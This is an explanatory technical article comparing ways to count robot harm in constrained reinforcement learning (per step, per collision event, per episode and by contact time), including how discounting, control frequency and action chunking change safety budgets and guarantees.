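# Counting physical harm by robots: per control step, per collision event, per episode and by contact time

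## What a safety budget counts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually favors the actions that score well. Roboticists use this method to train policies, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. If a robot arm is scored only on how quickly it clears a table, the score gives it no incentive to go around a glass it could push through. Engineers therefore often record harm as a second number and set a limit, called the safety budget, on how much harm the robot may cause on average.

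A typical safety budget is "at most 2 units of cost per attempt", which means little until the unit is defined. A unit could be one step of the robot's control loop spent in collision, one whole collision from first touch to release, one attempt in which the robot hit anything, or one second of contact. Papers on robot safety use more than one of these units, sometimes under the same name, and a policy that comfortably meets a budget in one unit can far exceed it in another.

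Several kinds of evidence can inform the choice of what a safety budget counts. Training experiments show how policies behave after learning under different kinds of limits. Robot benchmarks show which units researchers publish and how much the resulting rates differ. Measurements of physical contact show how long collisions last and what difference the duration makes. Records of machines in use show what people count when someone could be hurt or property damaged.

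### Steps, episodes and costs

A policy runs in a loop. It receives an observation and outputs an action, the robot moves, and the loop repeats. One pass through the loop is a control step, and the number of steps per second of robot time is the control frequency, in hertz (Hz). At 20 Hz, a control step lasts a twentieth of a second. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the reset to success, failure or a time limit. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars. An episode ended when the arm's tip came within 3 cm of its goal, or after 100 steps.

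Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and a language instruction to movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the observation as one or more images, sometimes with joint positions and the gripper's pose, and the action as a vector of velocities, torques or changes of pose. A VLA often issues several future actions from one observation, called an action chunk, so one chunk covers several control steps. The policy in *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training VLAs inside a learned video simulator, commits to eight steps at a time, but the system estimates a separate probability of contact for each step.

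The environment returns the cost at every control step, as a number separate from the reward. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds where a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazard zones and fragile vases. After each step, the program receives the new observation, the reward, an end-of-episode marker and a record containing the cost. By default the cost is 1 if the robot did something unsafe on that step and 0 otherwise. If a robot enters a hazard zone and touches a vase on the same step, the cost is either 2 or 1, depending on a setting. The published experiments used 1, so they counted the two breaches as one. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, works the same way for most of its constraints, with a cost of 1 whenever the robot leaves its permitted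 region or touches the ground with a restricted limb. A few of its other costs grow with the size of the breach.

A safety budget counts harm separately from the reward. A designer who folds harm into the reward has to guess a penalty weight, and Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can check before training which weight corresponds to the safety they want. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Hao trained with a penalty and had a similar problem. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger gave the arm a proper clearance from the pillars in only one or two of ten training runs.

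### The budget

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which papers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions open to the policy, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit. In the form that Ray and colleagues used, the problem is:

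maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, the sums run over the T steps of an episode, E[·] is the average over many episodes run with the same policy, and d is the budget. The mathematics does not determine d, and Safety Gym provides no default, so the person who runs the training chooses it.

A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract an adjustable penalty for harm from the reward. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average cost exceeds d and falls when it does not. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*, describe the usual timing, in which λ is updated after episodes finish, using their total cost. The penalty weight therefore responds to harm only through that total, so it matters a great deal what the total includes.

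The limit also applies to an average over episodes. Nine episodes with no cost and one with 20 units average 2. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated cars to a budget of 25 per episode. In the setting with the densest traffic, policies from a standard training method exceeded a cost of 25 in 39.2% of test episodes and 100 in 31.6%. Those shares alone put the average above 25, so these policies missed the budget as well as spreading the harm unevenly.

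Many papers discount the cost too, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include this factor in the limit on expected total cost, which they call one of the most popular formulations. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 400 weighs less than 2% as much as one at the start. A discounted total is therefore not a count, and the four counts all use plain sums.

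### Four ways to count

Suppose that cₜ = 1 whenever harmful contact is present at step t, and cₜ = 0 otherwise.

The step count, S = Σ cₜ, is the number of steps in the episode with a violation. This is the sum in the CMDP's inequality, so using a 0-or-1 cost in a standard training method sets a budget on steps with a violation, even if the designer didn't intend that.

The event count is N = Σ cₜ(1 − cₜ₋₁), with c₀ = 0. The product equals 1 only on a step where contact is present and was absent one step earlier, so the sum counts the times contact begins. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) uses the same idea in a benchmark for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, defining a collision event as a maximal run of consecutive collision steps. It recommends reporting steps and events together, because a fix that stops an agent from pressing against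 a wall can sharply reduce the number of collision steps while splitting the remaining contact into more events. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated streets, records one violation each time an agent walks into the roadway outside a marked crossing, and its log can also supply costs for training. An event cost depends on the previous step, so the state of the CMDP has to include whether the robot was already in contact.

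The episode flag is F = max cₜ, or equivalently 1 − Π(1 − cₜ). It equals 1 if the episode contains any violation and 0 otherwise, and its average over many episodes is the episode violation rate. *VLA-Stem* (2026), which adds a safety mechanism to existing VLAs, reports this rate over 3,200 episodes for each combination of task and scenario. The flag can also serve as a constraint in training. Wachi and colleagues compare a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps with a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode. They describe the second as quite challenging to solve directly, and most earlier work uses an approximation instead.

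Contact time is the number of seconds the episode spends in harmful contact. Calculated from the same signal, it is τ = S/f, where f is the control frequency. A force sensor or physics simulator gives a better estimate if it runs at a higher frequency than the policy. Measuring contact time requires a clock, but the benchmark by Pham and colleagues counts an agent's discrete moves (a forward step or a turn) rather than seconds.

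### One episode with three contacts

For example, a 20-second episode at 20 Hz has 400 control steps of 0.05 s each. In this episode, the robot makes three harmful contacts: it taps one object for 0.05 s, brushes another for 0.5 s, and later presses against a third for 2 s. For simplicity, each contact starts and ends on a step boundary.

The tap then lasts 1 step, the brush 10 and the press 40, so the step count is 1 + 10 + 40 = 51. If they occupy step 60, steps 150 to 159 and steps 300 to 339, the product cₜ(1 − cₜ₋₁) in the event formula equals 1 only at steps 60, 150 and 300, so there are 3 events. The largest cₜ is 1, so the episode is flagged. Contact time is 51/20 = 2.55 s. The press accounts for almost four fifths of the steps and contact time, but only a third of the events.

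| Count | This episode | What a budget of 2 per episode allows, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | 51 steps | 2 steps, which is 0.1 s of contact at 20 Hz |
| Event count | 3 events | 2 contacts of any length |
| Episode flag | 1 | Anything, since the flag never exceeds 1 |
| Contact time | 2.55 s | 2 s of contact, which is 40 steps at 20 Hz |

One bad episode does not violate a budget set on an average. If a policy behaved like this in every episode, what would it have to change to stay within the budget?

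A budget of 2 steps forces the robot to give up both the press and the brush, leaving only the tap and one step to spare. A budget of 2 events requires it to drop only one contact, which can be any of the three. If it drops the tap, it still presses and brushes for 2.5 s in every episode. A budget of 2 seconds allows all three contacts if the robot lets go of the third object 0.55 s sooner. A budget of 2 on the flag requires no change, because a flag budget only constrains the policy if it is below 1. A budget of 0.02, for example, would allow two flagged episodes in a hundred, and this policy is flagged in every episode, which is 50 times the budget.

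Each of these readings is valid. The step budget is by far the strictest of the four here, partly because the control frequency is 20 Hz. At a lower frequency, the same two steps would cover more time.

### Training units and reporting units

Researchers choose a training unit, which the cost signal counts while the policy learns, and a reporting unit, which they use to count harm in the results. The two often differ, sometimes for good reason. A signal at every step gives the learning algorithm more information, while most readers will want to know how often the robot hit something.

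Hao offers a simple case without a budget. During training, the arm receives a penalty for each step its tip spends inside a pillar. The main result is the share of episodes in which the arm reaches its goal without a collision. A policy that clips a pillar for one step in every episode can receive very little penalty and still have a success rate of zero.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead starts with one yes-or-no label per episode, recording whether anything unsafe happened. A separate vision-language model rates the danger in every frame, and its ratings are calibrated using the episode's label, copied to each frame. The policy then trains on the per-frame estimates. The results include both a step-based measure, the mean summed cost per episode, and an episode-based one, the rate of successes without any violation.

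During training, *SafeDojo* predicts a probability of contact for every step and holds the average of the 16 highest probabilities in each imagined run to a budget of 0.2. This average differs from all four counts. The final policy's average was 0.101, about half the budget. On the task used for these checks, moving a bowl to a plate past an obstacle, 28% of the policy's test episodes still contained a collision, and the average episode had 8.72 steps in contact. These results are compatible because 0.101 is an average of predicted probabilities, while the other two figures count simulated contacts. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the training budget does not establish that the original constraint holds in deployment.

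A single total can mix units. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts violations of some safety rules at every step where they occur and violations of others only once, at the end of each violating stretch.

It is hard to tell from a published measure's name what it counts. Tetteh and Fleming define the violation rate as the share of episodes with a cost above 25, so an episode with a cost of 20 is not a violation. Li and colleagues define a safety violation rate as the share of episodes with at least one unsafe action, which is the same as the episode flag. Their collision rate is the number of collision events in each episode divided by its number of steps, averaged over episodes. Ray and colleagues' cost rate is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. For the 400-step episode with three contacts, Li and colleagues' violation rate is 100%,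 their collision rate is 0.75%, and the cost rate is 12.75%.

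## How the counts relate mathematically

The 400-step episode with three contacts has a flag (F) of 1, an event count (N) of 3 and a step count (S) of 51. In every episode, F ≤ N ≤ S. If there is any violation, the first violating step begins an event, so the event count is at least 1. Each event lasts at least one step and no two events share a step, so the step count is at least as large as the event count.

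Averages over many episodes keep the same order. The average flag is the probability that an episode contains a violation, which gives

P(any violation) ≤ E[N] ≤ E[S]

The flag and the event count agree if no episode has more than one event. The event count and the step count agree if every event lasts a single step. If the environment ends each episode at its first violating step, all three are equal. Otherwise, the gap between events and steps depends on how long the events last:

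E[S] = E[N] × L

Here L is the mean event length in steps, or all violating steps divided by all events. The average has to be taken over events, not episodes. For example, if one episode has a single 40-step contact and another has four 1-step contacts, there are 44 violating steps in 5 events, so L is 8.8. Averaging within each episode first gives 20.5. Multiplying that by 2.5 events per episode predicts about 51 violating steps per episode, but the true figure is 22.

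The event count splits in the same way, into the probability of any violation and m, the mean number of events in an episode that has at least one:

E[S] = P(any violation) × m × L

For a policy that repeats the three-contact episode every time, the step count per episode is 1 (the fraction of episodes with contact) × 3 (contacts per episode) × 17 (average steps per contact) = 51. A new policy with half the step count of an old one may touch things in fewer episodes, touch fewer things per episode, or let go sooner, and the step count alone does not show which.

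### What a step budget leaves open

Two policies can meet the same budget, an average of 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, and still differ in episode violation rate and event count. A "spread" policy has 25 violating steps in every episode, so its episode violation rate is 100%. A "concentrated" policy has no violations in 39 episodes out of 40 and a violation at all 1,000 steps of the remaining one, so its rate is 2.5%. The event counts can differ even more. If the spread policy's violations are all separate one-step taps, it has 25 events per episode, while the concentrated policy has one event per 40 episodes.

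These two policies mark the ends of the possible range. An episode of T steps has at most T violating steps, so E[S] ≤ T × P(any violation), and a policy that averages 25 violating steps in 1,000 must have a violation in at least 2.5% of its episodes. By Markov's inequality, the budget also limits the share of episodes with k or more violating steps to at most 25/k, so no more than a quarter of episodes can have 100 or more. For k = 1 this limit is 25, which adds no information because a probability is never greater than 1.

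Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a cumulative step budget allows violations in every episode as long as the total is small enough. They consider this unsuitable for driving, where a single collision is unacceptable. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, worry that harm can be concentrated in some episodes because episodes with low totals offset those with high ones.

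### Other kinds of limit

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven ways to write a safety constraint. The table shows five representative kinds for a 0-or-1 cost, with thresholds chosen to compare the two policies. The spread policy's 25 violating steps are assumed to fall at random times in the episode.

| Kind of limit | Condition | What it limits | Spread policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
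| Expected cumulative | E[S] ≤ 25 | Average step count | Meets it | Meets it |
| Expected per-step | P(cₜ = 1) ≤ 0.025 at every step | Chance of a violation at each step | Meets it | Meets it |
| Almost-sure cumulative | S ≤ 25 with probability 1 | Step count of every single episode | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Almost-sure per-step | cₜ = 0 at every step, with probability 1 | Every count, at zero | Breaks it | Breaks it |
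| Whole-episode probability | P(any violation) ≤ 0.05 | Average episode flag | Breaks it | Meets it |

None of the seven forms counts events directly, so a designer who wants to limit the number of events has to put an event cost into one of the cumulative forms.

The expected per-step limit adds little to the cumulative limit here. The chances of a violation at each step add up to the expected number of steps with a violation, so a limit of 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps allows at most 25 per episode, the same as the cumulative limit. Any policy that meets the per-step limit therefore also meets the cumulative one, but Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that the reverse can fail. A robot that bumped the same table at step 300 of every episode would break the per-step limit, because its chance of a violation at that step would be 1. A robot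 that rarely got stuck but stayed stuck for the whole episode would still meet the limit, because its chance of a violation at any one step would be low.

Enforcing a separate limit for every step is also impractical in long episodes. Zhao and colleagues instead limit the expected value of the highest single-step cost in the episode. This is stricter than the per-step problem, although they present it as a rewriting of that problem. With a 0-or-1 cost, the highest single-step cost is the episode flag, so their limit applies to the episode violation rate. The spread policy has only a 2.5% chance of a violation at any given step, yet its highest cost is 1 in every episode. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) limits the highest cost in individual episodes with high probability, rather than only its average.

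Almost-sure limits suit cases where one violation could be catastrophic. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of planetary rovers, for which safety on average is not enough. They show that a robot can apply a cumulative limit of this kind one step at a time by tracking the remaining budget. Without discounting, a budget of 25 falls by 1 at each violating step, and once it reaches 0 the robot may not violate again. A robot pressed into a corner at that point may have no permitted action left, because it may need several steps to get free. Their method assumes that an emergency stop, which resets the robot, is always available.

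Gan and Mandal still limit the expected cost, but they apply the limit again after every history the robot could reach. From each of those points on, the expected discounted cost of the remaining steps must stay below a threshold for the current state. This can exclude the concentrated policy, because once the robot is stuck for the rest of a 1,000-step episode, its expected remaining cost is far above 25 if later steps count almost as much as earlier ones.

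This stronger protection makes the best policy harder to describe. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, a process starts in either of two states, and both lead to a third state where the only rewarding action costs 1. One starting state allows no future cost and the other allows a cost of 1. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, must always give up the reward because the third state doesn't show where the episode began. A policy with memory can take the reward whenever the starting state allows it. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with memory in polynomial time, but the policy may slightly exceed the limits.

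### Capping the episode violation rate with a step budget

A whole-episode limit matches a common safety requirement, such as "no more than one run in twenty may include a collision". But it is awkward for standard learning methods, which improve a policy by estimating how small changes to it affect a sum of per-step quantities. A step count is such a sum, like the reward, so existing algorithms can handle it directly. Chen and colleagues attribute the popularity of cumulative limits partly to the long lack of a usable formula for the gradient of the whole-episode probability.

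Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, showed that a step budget can stand in for the whole-episode limit. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the robot stays in the safe set for the entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that a policy has this property if its average share of unsafe steps is at most δ/T. Multiplying by the T steps of the episode turns this into a budget of δ violating steps:

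if E[S] ≤ δ, then P(any violation) ≤ δ

The chance of any violation in an episode is at most E[S]. This follows from the chain of inequalities, and the union bound (Boole's inequality) proves it directly. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and the chances of a violation at each step sum to E[S]. The steps do not have to be independent, which matters because contact at one step makes contact at the next very likely.

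For δ = 0.05 and T = 500 steps, the robot must be safe at 99.99% of steps on average. Paternain and colleagues also show that a policy this safe exists if some policy has a violation in at most δ/T of its episodes, which is one in 10,000 here. Even if that policy violated at all 500 steps of each of those episodes, it would average at most 0.05 violations per episode.

Meeting the step budget is sufficient to meet the whole-episode limit, but not necessary. Suppose 5% of a policy's episodes contain one 20-step contact and the rest contain none. The policy exactly meets a 5% whole-episode limit, but it averages 1 violating step per episode, which is 20 times the step budget of 0.05. To meet that budget with contacts of the same length, it would have to reduce the share of episodes with a contact to 0.25%, or one in 400. In general, the step budget is m × L times stricter than the whole-episode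 limit. If all of a policy's violating episodes are like the three-contact one, that factor is 51.

Multiplying the budget by the observed event length would correct for this only if event length stayed the same, but it depends on the policy, which training changes. In the 20-step example, the correction would raise the budget from 0.05 to 1. A robot that learned to let go after one step could then touch something in every episode and still average 1 violating step per episode, so the larger budget would permit a violation rate of 100%.

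Chen and colleagues also bound how much reward the stricter budget can lose. A policy that meets a 5% whole-episode limit averages at most 25 violating steps per 500-step episode, because at most 5% of episodes have any. The best reward under the whole-episode limit therefore lies between the best rewards under step budgets of 0.05 and 25. Those two rewards differ by at most λδ(T − 1)/T, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the strict problem, written as a limit on the average share of safe steps. The loss is therefore small if the strict limit is easy to satisfy and can be large if it is hard. The result assumes that the policy class can represent any behaviour. At δ = 0 the two limits coincide, since an episode has no violating steps exactly when its flag is 0.

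### When later steps weigh less

Discounting weakens this guarantee, because a late violation adds little to a discounted total. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out by how much in their Proposition 4. With weights that fall from 1 at the first step to γᵀ⁻¹ at the last, their constraint keeps the expected discounted number of violating steps at or below δ times the average weight. The proposition then states that

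P(any violation) ≤ δ × κ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)γᵀ⁻¹)

The factor κ(γ) is the average weight divided by the last weight. The proof uses the fact that the last weight is the smallest, so dividing the discounted total by it gives a number at least as large as the plain count of violating steps. Since the constraint caps the discounted total at δ times the average weight, it caps the plain count at δ × κ(γ). By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is also at most δ × κ(γ). The proposition also covers a smoothed cost, which gives the robot less credit for a safe step near the edge of the safe set.

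With δ = 0.05 and 500 steps, the formula gives:

| γ | Average weight | Last weight | κ(γ) | Upper bound on P(any violation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.787 | 0.607 | 1.297 | 0.065 |
| 0.99 | 0.199 | 0.00664 | 29.9 | 1.50 |

At γ = 0.999 the guarantee weakens only from 5% to 6.5%. At γ = 0.99 the probability bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

No proof could give a tighter bound, because some policies reach this one. At γ = 0.99 the constraint allows a discounted total of 0.05 × 0.199, or about 0.0099. A violation at the last step adds only 0.0066, so a robot could hit something at the end of every episode and still satisfy the constraint. A robot that violated only at the first step could do so in only 1% of episodes. The discounted constraint therefore limits violations much more strictly at the start of an episode than at the end.

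Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid and drone policies with γ = 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps or more, so Proposition 4 did not guarantee the low violation rates they observed. They acknowledge that the guarantee is loose compared with the safety they achieved. Their remedy is to divide the limit by κ(γ), which lowers the allowed discounted total to δγᵀ⁻¹, or 0.00033 in this example, and restores the 5% guarantee. But a robot whose violations all came at the first step could then have a violation in only about one of every 3,000 episodes. Paternain and colleagues had derived the same total for tasks with no fixed end, where it guarantees safety only up to a chosen step T.

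*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead applies a discounted limit of 0.1 at every state the robot visits, so discounting always starts from the robot's current state. At γ = 0.99, for example, a one-step violation that is sure to happen 230 steps ahead adds slightly less than 0.1 to the discounted sum. This is within the limit, but the same violation exceeds it as the robot gets closer. All these figures assume a fixed control frequency, since a higher one puts more steps into each second and changes κ(γ).

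### The cost of one more moment of contact

The counts also give a robot different incentives while an episode is under way. Suppose the robot is about to take step t and could either avoid harmful contact or not. If it makes contact, each count rises by the following amount:

- **Step count:** 1, whatever happened before.
- **Event count:** 1 − cₜ₋₁, which is 1 for a new contact and 0 for a continuing one.
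- **Episode flag:** (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₜ₋₁), which is 1 if the episode has been clean so far and 0 otherwise.

Each control step in contact adds one step's duration to the contact time, so contact time is proportional to the step count. The table shows the counts these rules give for the 400-step episode, with its tap at step 60, brush at steps 150 to 159 and press at steps 300 to 339.

| Change to the episode | Step count | Event count | Episode flag |
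|---|---|---|---|
| The press lasts 20 steps longer | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot lets go for one step in the middle of the press | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The robot makes another one-step tap at step 380 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The robot avoids the tap at step 60 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The robot avoids all three contacts | −51 | −3 | −1 |

Under a Lagrangian method, each unit of cost reduces the policy's reward by λ. With a step cost, a robot that presses against an object loses λ at every step, so it has a reason to let go as soon as staying earns less than λ per step. With an event cost, it loses λ only at first touch, and pressing for longer adds no penalty. Letting go can even be a disadvantage, because touching the object again incurs another λ. Under an event cost, a robot that nudges a fragile box with five separate one-step taps therefore loses 5λ, while one that leans on the box for 200 steps loses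 λ.

With a flag cost, the tap at step 60 brings the episode's cost to its maximum. The brush and the press that follow add nothing, and neither does anything else the robot hits in the remaining 340 steps. The flag therefore strongly deters the first violation but not later ones.

To write the flag as a sum of per-step costs, the state has to include whether a violation has already occurred, just as an event cost requires information about the previous step. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) shows why costs based on a maximum need memory. The expected maximum from one state onward cannot be computed from the expected maxima of the next states alone, so the method adds the highest cost so far to the state. Zhao and colleagues do the same and count only increases in that maximum as cost. With a 0-or-1 cost, this memory is a single bit.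 A policy that cannot observe the bit cannot fully exploit the fact that violations after the first add no cost, because its other observations do not show for certain whether one has already occurred.

Grading contacts by severity restores part of the deterrent. If severity is measured by contact force and a robot makes contacts of 5, 12 and 8 newtons, Zhao and colleagues' rule adds 5, then 7, then 0, for a total of 12. A later contact increases the total whenever it is harder than every earlier one.

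The same arithmetic affects how easily a policy can learn. If the policy shortens a 40-step contact to 39 steps, the step count falls by 1, but the event count and the flag don't change until the contact disappears. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train on the summed cost, although they require a given share of episodes to contain no violation.

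## How control frequency and episode length change the numbers

The episode with three contacts has a step count of 51 because the robot runs at 20 Hz. The same 20 seconds would contain 100 control steps at 5 Hz and 1,000 at 50 Hz, instead of 400. The step count would rise or fall with the frequency even if the robot made exactly the same movements and touched the same objects for the same 2.55 seconds.

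Suppose the system checks for contact once per control step, at the step boundary, and contacts begin at random times relative to these checks. The expected number of steps counted as contact is then the contact time multiplied by the control frequency.

| | 5 Hz | 20 Hz | 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a control step | 0.2 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Steps from the tap (0.05 s) | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
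| Steps from the brush (0.5 s) | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Steps from the press (2 s) | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected step count | 12.75 | 51 | 127.5 |
| Expected event count | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Contact time that a budget of 2 steps allows | 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 0.04 s |

The tap contributes a quarter of a step on average at 5 Hz because a check every 0.2 s falls inside a 0.05 s contact only one time in four. The other three times, the tap is missing from the log. If a robot made one such tap in every episode and no other contact, a 5 Hz log would show an episode violation rate of 25% instead of 100%. When a contact of d seconds is shorter than a control step, the chance of missing it is 1 − d × f, where f is the control frequency in Hz.

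Short gaps disappear in the same way. If the robot lets go for 0.05 s in the middle of the press, a 5 Hz log will merge the two halves into one event three times out of four. At a high frequency, an object that rattles against the gripper may produce a long series of events. An evaluator can limit this by requiring a minimum gap, in seconds, before a new touch counts as a new event.

Dividing by the number of steps removes the effect of control frequency from some measures but not others. The cost rate is 12.75% at all three frequencies because the number of violating steps grows in proportion to the total. But Li and colleagues' collision rate, which divides collision events by steps, falls from 2.25% at 5 Hz to 0.75% at 20 Hz and 0.3% at 50 Hz, so the robot looks safer because its control loop runs faster.

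### Measuring cost in seconds

Multiplying each step's cost by the step's duration corrects for control frequency. The sum then estimates contact time, and the budget is in seconds. In the example, 12.75 × 0.2, 51 × 0.05 and 127.5 × 0.02 all equal 2.55 s. This corrects the average, but individual episodes can still be wrong. At 5 Hz, a missed tap still adds nothing, and a detected one adds 0.2 s, four times its true length.

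In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) scale rewards the same way. They treat the robot's task as a continuous process that the policy samples every δt seconds, and they distinguish physical time from algorithmic time, which is the number of steps. They multiply the reward by δt and raise the discount factor γ to the power δt, and both changes are also needed for a cost.

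The discount factor for a new control frequency is the old factor raised to the power of the old frequency divided by the new one. One step at 10 Hz lasts as long as five steps at 50 Hz, so a discount factor of 0.99 at 50 Hz becomes 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, at 10 Hz. As a rule of thumb, a policy's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, or 2 s at 50 Hz. Keeping 0.99 at 10 Hz would lengthen the horizon to 10 s, while changing to 0.951 would keep it at about 2 s.

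The conversion also affects κ(γ), the factor by which discounting loosens Mestres and colleagues' guarantee. For a 10-second episode with γ = 0.99, κ is 29.9 at 50 Hz and 1.7 at 10 Hz. Converting γ to 0.951 for 10 Hz raises κ to 29.3, close to its value at 50 Hz.

Penalty weights need converting too. At 50 Hz, a penalty of 0.1 per violating step adds up to 5 per second of contact. If an engineer switches to measuring contact in seconds but keeps the weight at 0.1, the penalty for the same contact becomes 50 times smaller.

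One disadvantage of a budget in seconds is that it doesn't by itself cap the episode violation rate, because a contact can be arbitrarily short. By the union bound, a budget of 0.05 violating steps per episode caps that rate at 5%. To guarantee the same cap, a budget in seconds can allow an average of only 2.5 ms of contact per episode at 20 Hz, or 1 ms at 50 Hz.

### Physics steps, control steps and model calls

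A robot simulation usually runs at three rates. The simulator moves objects and computes forces in short physics steps, the robot receives a new action at every control step, and a large model may run only once every several control steps. At a control frequency of 20 Hz, for example, each control step contains 25 physics steps of 2 ms. The simulator can report contact at every physics step, so the environment's code has to combine 25 values into a single cost.

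The table applies four ways of combining them to the three-contact episode, again with contacts that begin at random moments.

| Cost for each control step | 5 Hz | 20 Hz | 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over physics steps | 1,275 | 1,275 | 1,275 |
| Maximum | about 16 | about 54 | about 130 |
| Last value | 12.75 | 51 | 127.5 |
| Mean | 12.75 | 51 | 127.5 |

The sum depends on the length of the physics step, not on the control frequency. Shortening the step from 2 ms to 1 ms would double the sum to 2,550. Under this rule, with 2 ms steps, a budget of 2 allows only 4 ms of contact.

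The maximum is 1 if there was contact at any physics step in the control step, so it records every contact, however brief. This makes it the best choice for an event count or an episode flag. But it overstates contact time by about one control step per contact, because a contact usually starts and ends partway through a control step and both of those steps count in full. The last value only records whether there was contact at the end of the control step, so it misses short contacts. Multiplying the mean by the length of the control step gives the exact contact time.

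The same choice arises with action repeat, where the policy picks an action and the robot applies it for several control steps. If a 20 Hz robot repeats each action four times, the learning algorithm receives 100 costs per episode instead of 400. Summing the four costs in each group keeps the episode total at 51. Taking their maximum gives about 15, and keeping only the last gives 12.75.

Even standard simulated tasks use very different control rates. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) lists control steps from 0.008 s to 0.05 s in tasks built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. A budget of 25 violating steps would allow 0.2 s of violation at the shortest step and 1.25 s at the longest.

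The model call matters most for VLAs, because one call can take longer than a control step. According to the survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a call takes 50 to 300 ms, while a robot's joints need new targets at 50 Hz or more. Action chunks give the robot targets to follow between calls. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of actions in a chunk, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk. The execution horizon is often much shorter.

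Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a Physical Intelligence model that controls several kinds of robot. It predicts 50 actions at a time, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them. A pair of UR5e industrial arms runs at 20 Hz, and all the other robots at 50 Hz. An earlier model from the company, *π*0.6* (2025), also outputs joint commands at 50 Hz. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, test three VLAs at 20 Hz with five executed actions per chunk. *MIRTH* (2026) predicts ten actions from data recorded at 10 Hz, and *CT-VAM* (2026) controls a real robot at 20 Hz, advancing four actions with each new chunk.

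| System | Control frequency | Actions predicted | Actions executed per chunk | Time executed per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues, UR5e arms | 20 Hz | 50 | 15 or 25 | 0.75 or 1.25 s |
| Ai and colleagues, other robots | 50 Hz | 50 | 15 or 25 | 0.3 or 0.5 s |
| Wen and colleagues | 20 Hz | 10 or 16 | 5 | 0.25 s |
| *CT-VAM* | 20 Hz | not given here | 4 | 0.2 s |

A step budget therefore allows different contact times even for a single model. If π0.7 had a budget of 25 violating steps, it could be in contact for 1.25 s on the UR5e arms but only 0.5 s on the other robots. Recording violations once per chunk would make the count coarser. With chunks of 0.5 s, a check at the end of each chunk would detect the 0.05 s tap only one time in ten. The per-step estimates in *SafeDojo* avoid this problem.

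Chunks also affect how long a contact lasts. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* points out that the policy doesn't use new observations while the robot executes a chunk. If the arm hits something partway through, only the low-level motor control responds, and it keeps holding the commanded positions whether or not that is appropriate. Wen and colleagues calculate the average age of the image behind each action as (H − 1)/2 + L steps, where H is the execution horizon and L is the model's delay in steps. With five actions per chunk and a delay of 200 ms, the average is 6 steps, or 0.3 s at 20 Hz. An unexpected contact will therefore often cause more than 2 violating steps before the policy can react. Since the robot can't reliably end contacts sooner, it has to avoid most of them to meet a budget of 2 steps per episode.

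*PACE* (2026) adjusts the execution horizon to the predicted movement instead of using the same horizon for smooth movement through free space and for contact. Shorter horizons let the policy react sooner but require more model calls and more transitions between separately generated chunks.

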